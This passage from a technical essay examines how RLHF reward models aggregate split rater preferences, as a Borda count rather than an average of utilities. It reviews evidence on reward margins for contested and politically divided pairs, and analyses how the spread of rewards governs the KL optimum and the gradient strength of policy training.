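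An identity in the same paper shows how the Borda score loses the strength of a preference. The score also averages over raters, but it first replaces each rater's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers. A student who desperately needs the grant can do no more than rank it first, so extreme preferences count for less than they would in a true average. This is a drawback in the Pell Grant case, but according to the paper, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

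The Borda score and expected utility produce the same ranking if hidden context only adds random noise to each rater's view, independently and in the same way for every answer. This assumption is reasonable for raters who misjudge answers at random, but not for political camps, whose members like one stance for the same reason that they dislike the other.

The fitted scores can rank answers in a different order from their average utilities, even when most raters prefer the answer with the higher average in every pair. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. The votes are almost those of the earlier A, B, C example, with B beating C by 90/10. The majority favors the answer with the higher average in each pair, but the fitted scores rank B above A.

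Vote shares alone do not determine which answer is better on average, so a cleverer method would not help. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves this with two answers and two possible populations. Everyone values A at 0. In the first population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse. Both populations split 50/50, so any method that uses only the votes will be wrong about one of them. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two answers, two raters and unlimited votes, the gap between the learned rewards and the true averages can be arbitrarily large.

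### An incentive to misreport

A rater who understands the Borda count can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the example where B leads A by 0.31, the 60% camp would rather see A on top. Its members already choose A every time, so they can't raise its score any further. But they can lower B's score by voting for C over B, even though they prefer B.

If a third of the camp does this, B's win rate against C drops to 80%, and A and B have equal scores. If more than a third does, A ranks first. The dishonest votes are on comparisons that do not include A, so checking raters' votes on A would not reveal them.

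This kind of manipulation requires some idea of how other people will vote and which answers could win. A contractor who judges unrelated pairs lacks this knowledge and has little motive to manipulate the result, but an organized group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might have both the knowledge and the motive.

### Direct preference optimization and majority labels

For DPO, Shirali and colleagues consider the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. With enough data, ranking answers by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The same holds for RLHF if training reaches the optimum of its objective. The answer with the highest Borda score gets the largest proportional increase in probability, although another answer may remain more common if the reference model strongly favored it. Without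 a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model, the policy would give only the top-ranked answer, a limit that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls the maximal Borda rule.

Majority labels lead to a different voting rule. If the developer replaces every split vote with the majority's choice, each vote share becomes 0 or 1, and an answer's average win rate is the fraction of its rivals it beats. Ranking answers by this fraction is equivalent to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks candidates by the number of head-to-head contests they win minus the number they lose. As *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains, the rule ignores the size of each victory.

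In the example with 60% and 40% camps, A beats both rivals and so comes first under Copeland, while Borda puts B first. With majority labels, an answer that beats every other answer always gets the top score, but contested prompts also get the large margins already seen with two answers.

Data with one vote per pair is a less obvious case. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well despite violating many standard requirements for voting rules, including respect for majorities, and identify conditions under which it meets them. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), one such condition is that a single evaluator labels each comparison. But a single vote is always the majority for its pair, so matching it shows little about what most of the wider rater pool would have chosen. When a reward model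 generalizes across many similar prompts with one vote each, those votes together act like vote shares, and the ranking is again the Borda ranking.

### Broad acceptability or blandness

An and Du note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that preference learning can implement the Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views. Researchers disagree about whether this accidental choice is a good one.

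An advantage of the Borda count is that it tends to favor broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, as Halpern and colleagues describe. That seems a sensible default for a chatbot that gives the same answer to people on both sides of a political question.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin defends Borda on other grounds. Under Kenneth Arrow's well-known independence condition, a group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how its members rank those two. Borda violates this condition because where voters place C can change the group's ranking of A and B. Maskin argues that the condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel. A voter who places C between B and A gives some evidence of seeing a wide gap between them. Maskin proves that only the Borda count satisfies a looser version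 of Arrow's condition together with several other standard requirements.

This defense is more convincing for elections than for reward models. Candidates in an election are usually distinct people, so when a voter ranks one between two others, that is some evidence of how much the voter prefers one of those two to the other. But if response C is only a clumsy paraphrase of response B, its place in the ranking is evidence of how the language model samples responses rather than how strongly raters feel about them.

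The opposing complaint is that Borda favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score. With these utilities, however, it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons against each rival, a margin of about 0.01, so a policy with a normal KL penalty would barely move toward it.

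Shirali and colleagues give a more realistic example using a Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favored each option. The third option had the highest Borda score, even though every group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as an alternative was enough to change the Borda winner.

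The Borda score reflects how raters ranked an answer against its rivals, but not whether they thought it was good, so it cannot show whether they found an answer balanced or bland. A left-wing rater who thinks the balanced answer is fair casts the same votes as one who thinks it is evasive but better than the right-wing answer. Asking raters which answers they accept, as Chua and colleagues did, would distinguish these two raters.

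Using Borda may also do little harm in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, as long as the answers compared in training resemble those the model gave before RLHF.

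## Whether trained reward models are flat on contested prompts

The first two premises can be tested. They imply that raters should split on value questions and that a reward model fitted to their votes should give the rival answers nearly equal scores. In practice, raters often split, but mostly over matters other than values, and trained reward models give the answers in those contested pairs far from equal scores.

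### What raters disagree about

The fullest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Both datasets previously included only a combined label for each pair of responses. Most of the prompts are real requests people made to chatbots.

In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers and could call it a tie or rate one answer slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one.

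They called a pair *diverging* if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater declared a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. The definition is fairly loose, since a three-to-one vote can count as diverging even though a 75% vote share implies a margin of 1.1.

To find out why raters disagreed, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

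| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
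| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

These categories involve some judgment. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even so, the main finding is clear. Matters such as length, complexity and the meaning of the request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, while errors influenced a much smaller share.

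Politics and morality have no category of their own and come up mainly among the refusals. In one MultiPref example, the question was why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologized and rejected the premise.

The first premise therefore holds more broadly than the argument needs. Raters often disagree, but ordinary preference data contains few disagreements over values, so a reward model has little opportunity to learn what those look like.

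### Reward margins on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. For each dataset, they trained one model on majority labels and another on every vote, then tested both on about 500 pairs left out of training.

They measured the probability that the reward model gave to whichever answer it scored higher, so 0.5 means a tie. In "agreed" pairs, no rater opposed the majority's choice, while in "strongly diverging" pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

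| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly diverging | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the diverging rows are about the same as the agreed row. They would be well below it if the second premise held for these models. Training on every vote reduced the margins on diverging pairs from about 1.4 to 0.7, but reduced those on agreed pairs by nearly as much. HelpSteer2 shows a small difference in the expected direction.

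The team also trained reward models to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly. When the training data included every rating, the predicted scores differed by 0.68 points on agreed pairs, 0.57 on diverging pairs and 0.69 on strongly diverging ones.

The probability is always measured for the response the reward model prefers, so it can never fall below 0.5, even if most raters rejected that response. Random scatter in the margins also raises it. If the margins on diverging pairs were spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.9, the average probability would be 0.66 without any consistent lean. The table therefore can't show whether the reward models systematically favor certain features, such as longer answers. It does show that the scores on individual split pairs are not close to tied, which matters because policy training uses the scores for individual prompts.

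A further test gave no sign that small margins indicate rater disagreement. It used AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a diverging pair has a smaller margin than an agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The reward models trained on every vote scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. With a few hundred test pairs, the shortfall from 0.5 could be due to chance.

The reward model trained on every MultiPref vote gave the answers it chose an average probability of 64.7%, and its choices matched 64.8% of the raters' votes. The model trained on majority labels was overconfident, with an average probability of 76.2% and a match of only 66.3%. Training on every vote therefore made the margins about the right size on average, but did not make them smaller on the pairs that divided people.

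The margins did shrink on pairs that most raters called a tie, although in theory ties and even splits should have the same effect. The difference probably arises because tied answers often resemble each other, so a reward model scores them alike whatever it has learned about raters. Answers that divide raters tend to differ visibly in length, format or compliance with the request, and the reward model can score those differences.

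*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor about time. Six leading reward models' scores correlated less with people's average ratings when raters disagreed or found the two answers similarly good. *Artificial Hivemind* concludes that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally. That may be true, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. When average ratings barely differ, there is little variation to predict, so the correlation will usually drop even if the reward model's scores are nearly flat.

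### Political and social statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues studied political questions more directly in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) by having three open reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements, and each pair shared a topic and was meant to match in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The difference was greater in the larger models, although these also had different training data.

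The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression with an overall effect of political side and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives these differences for the three reward models combined:

| Topic | Lead of the left-leaning statement, in reward points |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 |
| Animal rights | 1.36 |
| Infrastructure | 1.08 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 |
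| Labor unions | 0.67 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 |
| Immigration | 0.35 |
| Taxation | −0.13 |

The three reward models have different scales, so the figures are better for comparing topics than for calculating vote shares. Average margins were fairly small on immigration and taxation, but not on climate change.

None of this directly contradicts the second premise. If 70% of a rater pool prefers left-leaning answers, a faithful reward model should score those answers 0.85 higher. Fulay and colleagues did not have votes on these statements from the people whose preferences trained the reward models, so the lean could accurately reflect a left-leaning pool.

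In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every answer option for 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Elle used a softmax function to turn each question's scores into shares that add up to 1, with each option's share proportional to e raised to its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle then measured how close these shares were to the survey answers of 60 demographic groups, and made a similar comparison with participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models.

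The overall match depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match with all participants combined. But the order of the survey groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and people with more extreme political views were among the groups they matched worse.

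This result is odd given the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found. It may be that the method favors flat scores. A reward model that scored all options equally would give each the same share, which would fit a group whose members were spread across the options much better than a group that mostly agreed. A good match with some group therefore doesn't mean that a reward model has learned that group's opinions.

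The more recent *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) shows how an average can hide large margins. It tested 27 reward models on stereotypes, safety and moral judgment, and examined five closely. Leading reward models usually scored the stereotyped sentence lower when it was about race or religion, but higher when it was about gender or a profession. Combining the categories could give a bias score near zero even though the model had a clear preference in each. Similarly, a reward model could have no average political lean and still strongly favor one side or the other on each issue.

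Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that the wording of a test can determine its result. One 70-billion-parameter reward model picked the morally acceptable action in only 39% of matched pairs when every item answered the same fixed question, but in 99.6% when the prompt specified the kind of answer required. Results for isolated political statements may therefore poorly predict how a reward model scores answers in a conversation.

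The evidence on political stance is also getting old. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and the reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested were no newer. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test political stance, and the five reward models they studied most closely also date from 2024.

### Why real margins are not flat

Majority labels are part of the explanation, and Halpern and colleagues report that several high-profile projects train only on them. Fang and colleagues found that reward models trained on vote shares had smaller margins than those trained on majority labels. When the models trained on MultiPref were used to predict choices in a separate benchmark, the average squared error was 0.236 with vote shares and 0.295 with majority labels. Predicting 50% every time would have given 0.25.

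But majority labels can't be the full explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found similar margins on agreed and diverging pairs even when they trained the model on every vote.

**Too few votes per pair** adds noise to the training labels and makes the test less sensitive. If opinion in the whole pool is evenly divided, four raters will still all agree one time in eight. If 90% of the pool prefers one answer, at least one of four raters will dissent about a third of the time. Some contested pairs are therefore labeled "agreed" and some uncontested pairs "diverging", which must hide some of the difference between the two groups. This mislabeling would not by itself make the margins largest on the most divisive MultiPref pairs, although there were only 74 of those.

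Memorization seems less important here. Zhang and colleagues trained for up to ten passes through the data, enough to memorize many votes, but they kept the best-performing checkpoint and measured margins on unseen pairs. If memorization had badly inflated these margins, the average probability would have been well above the share of votes the model predicted correctly. When the training data included every vote, the two were almost equal.

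A skewed rater pool could explain much of the political lean. HelpSteer2's raters all lived in the United States, for example, and both datasets required fluent English. But the skew can't explain the results on diverging pairs, because the training and test votes for those came from the same pool. If raters in that pool disagree about a pair, the margin should be small regardless of who they are.

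Some raters are now AI models, which may not reproduce human disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of responses using a standard evaluation prompt, it picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that human raters disagreed about and 73% of those they agreed on. A reward model trained on such judgments would receive a fairly decisive label on many prompts that divide people.

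Generalization from consensus prompts fits the results well. If raters usually prefer more detail and a reward model learns to score it higher, the model will give a large margin to any pair in which one answer is much more detailed. People with different tastes are likely to disagree on those same pairs, and length was the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. This would explain why strongly diverging pairs had larger margins than other diverging pairs.

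Fulay and colleagues found something similar with political stance. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of factual material, such as science questions and encyclopedia facts, after removing the small amount of political content they found. The models still favored left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size. These margins must have come from something other than rater votes on political questions, since there were none.

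The reward models' lean might have come from superficial wording shared by true statements and left-leaning statements. To check, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only short sequences of words. Its lean resembled theirs on one dataset but not on the other three, so shared wording left most of the effect unexplained.

**The language model underneath** is another source of margins that don't come from raters' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. On the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Raters could hardly have caused that difference, since both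 reward models learned from the same choices.

The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 27 positively worded questions of this kind. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. On 27 negatively worded questions, such as what the worst thing ever is, the pattern reversed. The language models they were built on differed in the same way before any reward training.

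Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical settings. More preference data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. Reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 each have only about a tenth as many pairs, so the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on them probably kept many of Llama's existing tendencies. But the Love and Freedom results are about rankings and don't show how large the margins were.

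Inheritance and generalization are hard to tell apart in the existing studies. The factual reward models may have leaned left because of the facts they learned, because of associations already in the underlying language model, or because training on facts brought out those associations. Whichever explanation is right, when a prompt has few and divided votes, its score depends heavily on factors other than those votes.

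### An experiment to separate the causes

A good test would start with an accurate measure of the share of raters who prefer each answer. With 100 raters from a pool whose politics are known, the typical error for an evenly split pair would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 25 points for four raters. The test should include pairs of political answers that differ in stance but match in length and quality, pairs that differ only in style, and, for comparison, prompts on which raters agree.

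The researchers would record each margin in a fixed direction, such as the left-wing answer's score minus the right-wing answer's. That would distinguish a consistent lean from random scatter, which the measure used by Zhang and colleagues can't do. They could then train many reward models, changing one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | Change in training | Expected result if the cause matters |
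|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | Use every vote | Margins shrink mainly on contested pairs |
| Few votes per pair | Use more raters for the same pairs | Margins follow the true vote shares more closely |
| Memorization | Make fewer passes through the data | Extreme margins become less common, especially on training pairs |
| Skewed rater pool | Give each political camp equal weight | The average political lean moves toward zero |
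| Generalization from consensus prompts | Remove contested prompts, then vary the remaining data | Contested margins remain, and change with the consensus data |
| Underlying language model | Keep the data and replace the starting model | Contested margins change although the votes do not |

Several causes could operate together, so some runs should combine changes. For instance, using every vote might make little difference with 10,000 pairs but a large difference with 200,000, once the reward model has enough data to override what it inherited.

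Anyone with an open reward model could already compare its margins with rater vote shares on matters of taste, using the 25 judgments per pair in *Artificial Hivemind*, which would give reasonably accurate shares. The same comparison on political questions would need new votes from a balanced pool of raters.

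## How the spread of rewards governs the strength of training

Policy training depends on the scores a reward model gives, whether or not they match the raters' votes. The third premise is that training moves the policy less on prompts where those scores have a small spread. This premise is much safer as a claim about how fast training moves the policy than as a claim about where the policy would eventually end up.

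### Where training is heading

For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference model, which training multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

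β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) )

The policy does not affect the first term. The second term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better.

Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by e^(m/β), where m is A's reward margin over B and β is the strength of the penalty. If the margin is zero, the odds stay the same as in the reference model. Only the ratio of m to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

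### How far the optimum lies from the reference model

The distance between π* and the reference model depends on the reward variance, the square of the reward spread. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) includes a proof that makes the connection. Let t stand for 1/β, so that t = 0 means an infinitely strong penalty and no movement at all. As t rises, the KL divergence of the optimum from the reference model grows at the rate

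t · Var(r)

where the variance is over answers from the optimal policy for that t. If the variance stays close to its starting value s², adding up this growth from 0 to 1/β gives

KL( π* ‖ π_ref ) ≈ s² / (2β²)

Halving the spread therefore cuts the departure to about a quarter. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same expression for the KL divergence in the other direction, from the reference model to the optimum. The expression is exact when the rewards are normally distributed. For other distributions, it is the first term of a series whose later terms matter more as β gets smaller.

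### Two prompts compared

Suppose raters split 60/40 on a contested prompt and 95/5 on a consensus prompt. Suppose also that the reward model matches the votes and that the reference model gives each prompt's two answers equally often.

| | 60/40 prompt | 95/5 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | 0.41 | 2.94 |
| Reward variance at the start | 0.04 | 2.17 |
| Optimal share of the favored answer, β = 1 | 60% | 95% |
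| KL divergence from the reference model, β = 1 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Optimal share of the favored answer, β = 0.1 | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| KL divergence from the reference model, β = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

At β = 1, the optimum reproduces the vote shares exactly, and the policy moves about 25 times as far on the consensus prompt as on the contested one. The third premise predicts this pattern.

At β = 0.1 the pattern nearly disappears. The margin of 0.41 becomes an exponent of 4.1, and the answer that 60% of raters prefer makes up 98% of the policy's responses. The policy moves almost as far on the contested prompt as on the consensus prompt because it is near the limit on both. When two answers start out equally likely, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, which it reaches when the policy gives only one of them.

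The variance approximation does not account for this ceiling. At β = 1 it is accurate for the contested prompt but gives 1.08 for the consensus prompt, about twice the true value. At β = 0.1 it gives 2.1 for the contested prompt and 108 for the consensus prompt. Bae and colleagues also present the approximation as a lower bound when rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but this cannot be right in general. If half the answers are correct and β is 0.1, the bound is 12.5 and the true divergence is 4.3.

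Penalties are usually weak, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. In their formula for two answers, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times its vote share raised to the power 1/β, so vote shares are typically raised to the 10th power or higher. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters leads the policy to give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. For the policy to give that answer only 60% of the time at the same β, the raters would have to split 51/49.

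These figures assume that the reward margins are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Many developers rescale rewards before training, which changes the effect of a given β. Developers also often adjust β during a run to keep the overall KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. If most of the training prompts had flat rewards, this adjustment would weaken the penalty until the policy reached the target divergence, so the few remaining margins would have a larger effect on the policy.

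### What the reference model contributes

The optimum at β = 1 matches the vote shares only because the two answers start out equally likely. If the reference model gives the majority's answer 1% of the time, a 60/40 vote raises it to 1.5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model favors one answer so strongly that the trained model almost never gives the other, whatever the raters think. According to the paper, very unequal starting odds are common between individual responses, especially when they differ a lot in length.

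A weaker penalty gives the votes more weight relative to the reference model but also exaggerates them. With β = 0.1, the majority's answer rises from the same 1% start to 37%. No single β makes the policy match the vote shares on every prompt, because the starting odds differ between prompts.

Answers also differ in quality. Suppose an answer's reward is the sum of a part for stance and a part for quality, and good and bad writing are equally common on both sides. At the optimum, the stance part multiplies the odds between the stances by e^(m/β), where m is the margin due to stance alone, and the quality part shifts probability toward better writing within each stance.

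A contested prompt can therefore have a large reward spread without a strong push on stance. If quality contributes a variance of 1 and stance contributes 0.04, nearly all of the policy's movement on that prompt will be toward better writing. A large total spread or KL divergence does not show that the model's politics have changed.

### Why a small spread slows training

Developers usually stop training after a few passes through the prompts, before it reaches the optimum, partly because the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. The speed of training on each prompt therefore matters as much as the optimum.

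Reinforcement learning changes the policy by following a gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the average reward fastest. For one prompt, ignoring the KL penalty, the gradient is

∇V(x) = E_y [ ( r(x, y) − V(x) ) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where V(x) is the average reward of the policy's answers. Each answer pushes its own probability up or down according to how far its reward is above or below that average. If all the rewards are close to the average, all the pushes are weak.

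Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turn this into a theorem. With rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the length of the gradient satisfies

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ(x) · s(x)^(2/3)

Here s(x) is the reward spread, L is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and γ(x) measures how sensitive the model's next-token scores are to changes in its parameters. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient vanishes when the spread does, even if every answer the policy gives is bad.

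The bound is a loose upper limit on the gradient. If the spread falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. But if every reward on a prompt moves closer to the average by the same factor, the gradient shrinks by exactly that factor, as follows from its formula.

PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, maximizes a slightly different objective. Razin and colleagues prove that the same bound applies to PPO's gradient for a prompt at the start of each round of updates, and that the gradient can exceed the bound only to the extent that the policy has changed since the round began.

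### The contested prompt catches up

The two prompts from the table illustrate how this affects training over time. Suppose each prompt has its own adjustable parameter, the log-odds of its two answers, and there is no KL penalty. If the favored answer has probability q, the gradient is q(1 − q) times the margin. The gradient starts at 0.74 for the consensus prompt and 0.10 for the contested one.

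When the favored answer reaches 90% on the consensus prompt, it has reached only 61% on the contested prompt. If a developer stopped at this point, training would have worked mainly where raters agree.

The gap narrows with more training. When the consensus prompt reaches 99%, the contested prompt has reached 91%, and the contested prompt's gradient is slightly larger (0.033 against 0.029). The reward spread depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Once the policy nearly always gives the favored answer, nearly all its samples score alike, which leaves little to learn from that prompt. The spread on a contested prompt starts small but takes longer to disappear.

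A KL penalty would slow this catching up and eventually stop it. On the contested prompt, the probability of the majority's preferred answer would level off at 60% with β = 1, but at 98% with β = 0.1. A small reward margin therefore delays the shift toward the majority's answer, but a long run with a weak penalty would still leave the minority's answer with very little probability.

Variance also affects how much reward the model gains from one small step. The gain is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so it depends on the square of the spread. *Prompt replay* (2026) uses this argument to show that the most a prompt can contribute per step is proportional to its reward variance, provided the algorithm subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the minimum expected improvement is also proportional to the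 variance. For the two prompts above, the first step gains about 53 times as much reward on the consensus prompt as on the other.

Some developers act on this by choosing prompts with varied rewards. Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems that it currently solved 30% to 70% of the time. Its average score on five benchmarks was 30.1%, compared with 26.3% without the filter. A similar filter in RLHF would remove prompts whose responses all receive similar rewards.

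### Why Adam does not remove the imbalance

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the size of each update using the recent size of the gradients. Adam uses only the combined gradient for a batch of prompts, so it can enlarge the whole update when that gradient is small, but it can't increase the small share that comes from contested prompts.

When a batch contains one contested and one consensus prompt, the contested prompt initially contributes about one-seventh as much as the consensus prompt, even after Adam rescales the total. Because Adam rescales every parameter separately, a parameter that only contested prompts affected would get larger steps, but language models use most of their parameters for all kinds of prompts.

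A higher learning rate has the same limitation, since it enlarges every prompt's contribution alike.

### The experiments behind the bound

Razin and colleagues tested their theorem on GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets, by training two small language models (GPT-2 and T5-base) with PPO and Adam. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no reward spread even though the model's answers were poor. One was NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text. Before this training, the model often continued the passage instead of answering the question, so all its attempts scored about equally badly.

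Under reinforcement learning, average reward changed more on prompts with a larger initial spread of rewards. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between initial spread and this change was 0.48, compared with 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning on correct answers. On ToTTo, which asks for one-sentence descriptions of tables, the figures were 0.46 and 0.16. Since supervised fine-tuning also worked on prompts with little spread, the model was able to learn them.

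Another possible explanation was that the model had too few samples to find the good answers. To rule this out, the researchers switched to classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its guesses over several random labels for each example. They then rewarded a single correct label, which for some examples was not one the model had learned to guess. Reinforcement learning made little progress on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward.

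On NarrativeQA, the average training reward was 0.10 with the default settings. None of the usual remedies (higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and bonuses for varied output) raised it, but supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised it to 0.54.

These experiments are good evidence that flat rewards slow learning, but the rewards were flat for a different reason than on contested prompts. In the experiments, the model hardly ever gave a much better answer that was available. Once it began giving that answer, the spread would grow and learning would speed up. On a contested prompt, the model may already give both answers, and the spread is small because the reward model scores them alike. With two answers, the spread can never exceed half the margin between their scores. The theorem covers both situations, but the experiments tested only the first. They also used small models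 and no rewards learned from human feedback, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.

Gradient size depends on more than reward spread. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models on several kinds of task at once. Simple arithmetic produced squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those from harder mathematics. Within one kind of task, gradients tended to be larger when rewards, rescaled for each prompt, were further from their average, but this relationship did not hold across tasks, where the same deviation went with very different gradients.

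The bound allows for this through γ(x), which can vary from prompt to prompt. Political questions could therefore produce larger or smaller gradients than coding questions with the same reward spread. Wu and colleagues included no value questions, so their results don't show which.

### Reward variance and training time

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. The 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues closes this gap. When the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least

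C · ( average reward variance )^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty weight, the length of the answers and the model's sensitivity to its parameters. The result holds with or without a KL penalty. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer.

The main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and an existing reward model as the "ground truth" in place of human judgment. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the ground truth's scores without changing their order. They also adjusted the reward models to a common overall scale for a fair comparison.

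The squeezed reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Training with it raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward. Further experiments used reward models with up to 8 billion parameters and policies with up to about 3 billion.

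The squeezed reward model keeps the ranking and shrinks the margins, much as pooling is supposed to do on contested prompts. But it shrinks the margins on all prompts. The experiment compared whole training runs with different reward models, not contested and consensus prompts within one run.

The theorem has the same limitation, because its variance is an average over all the training prompts. In a training set made up equally of the 60/40 and 95/5 prompts from the table, the average variance is about 1.1. Making the contested prompts flat would lower it by only 2% and lengthen the minimum time by less than 1%. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 2025 bound about one flat prompt among many with a large spread. The 2023 bound does apply to individual prompts, but it limits only a prompt's contribution to the gradient, not how much the policy's answers to that prompt change.

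### Consensus prompts also change contested answers

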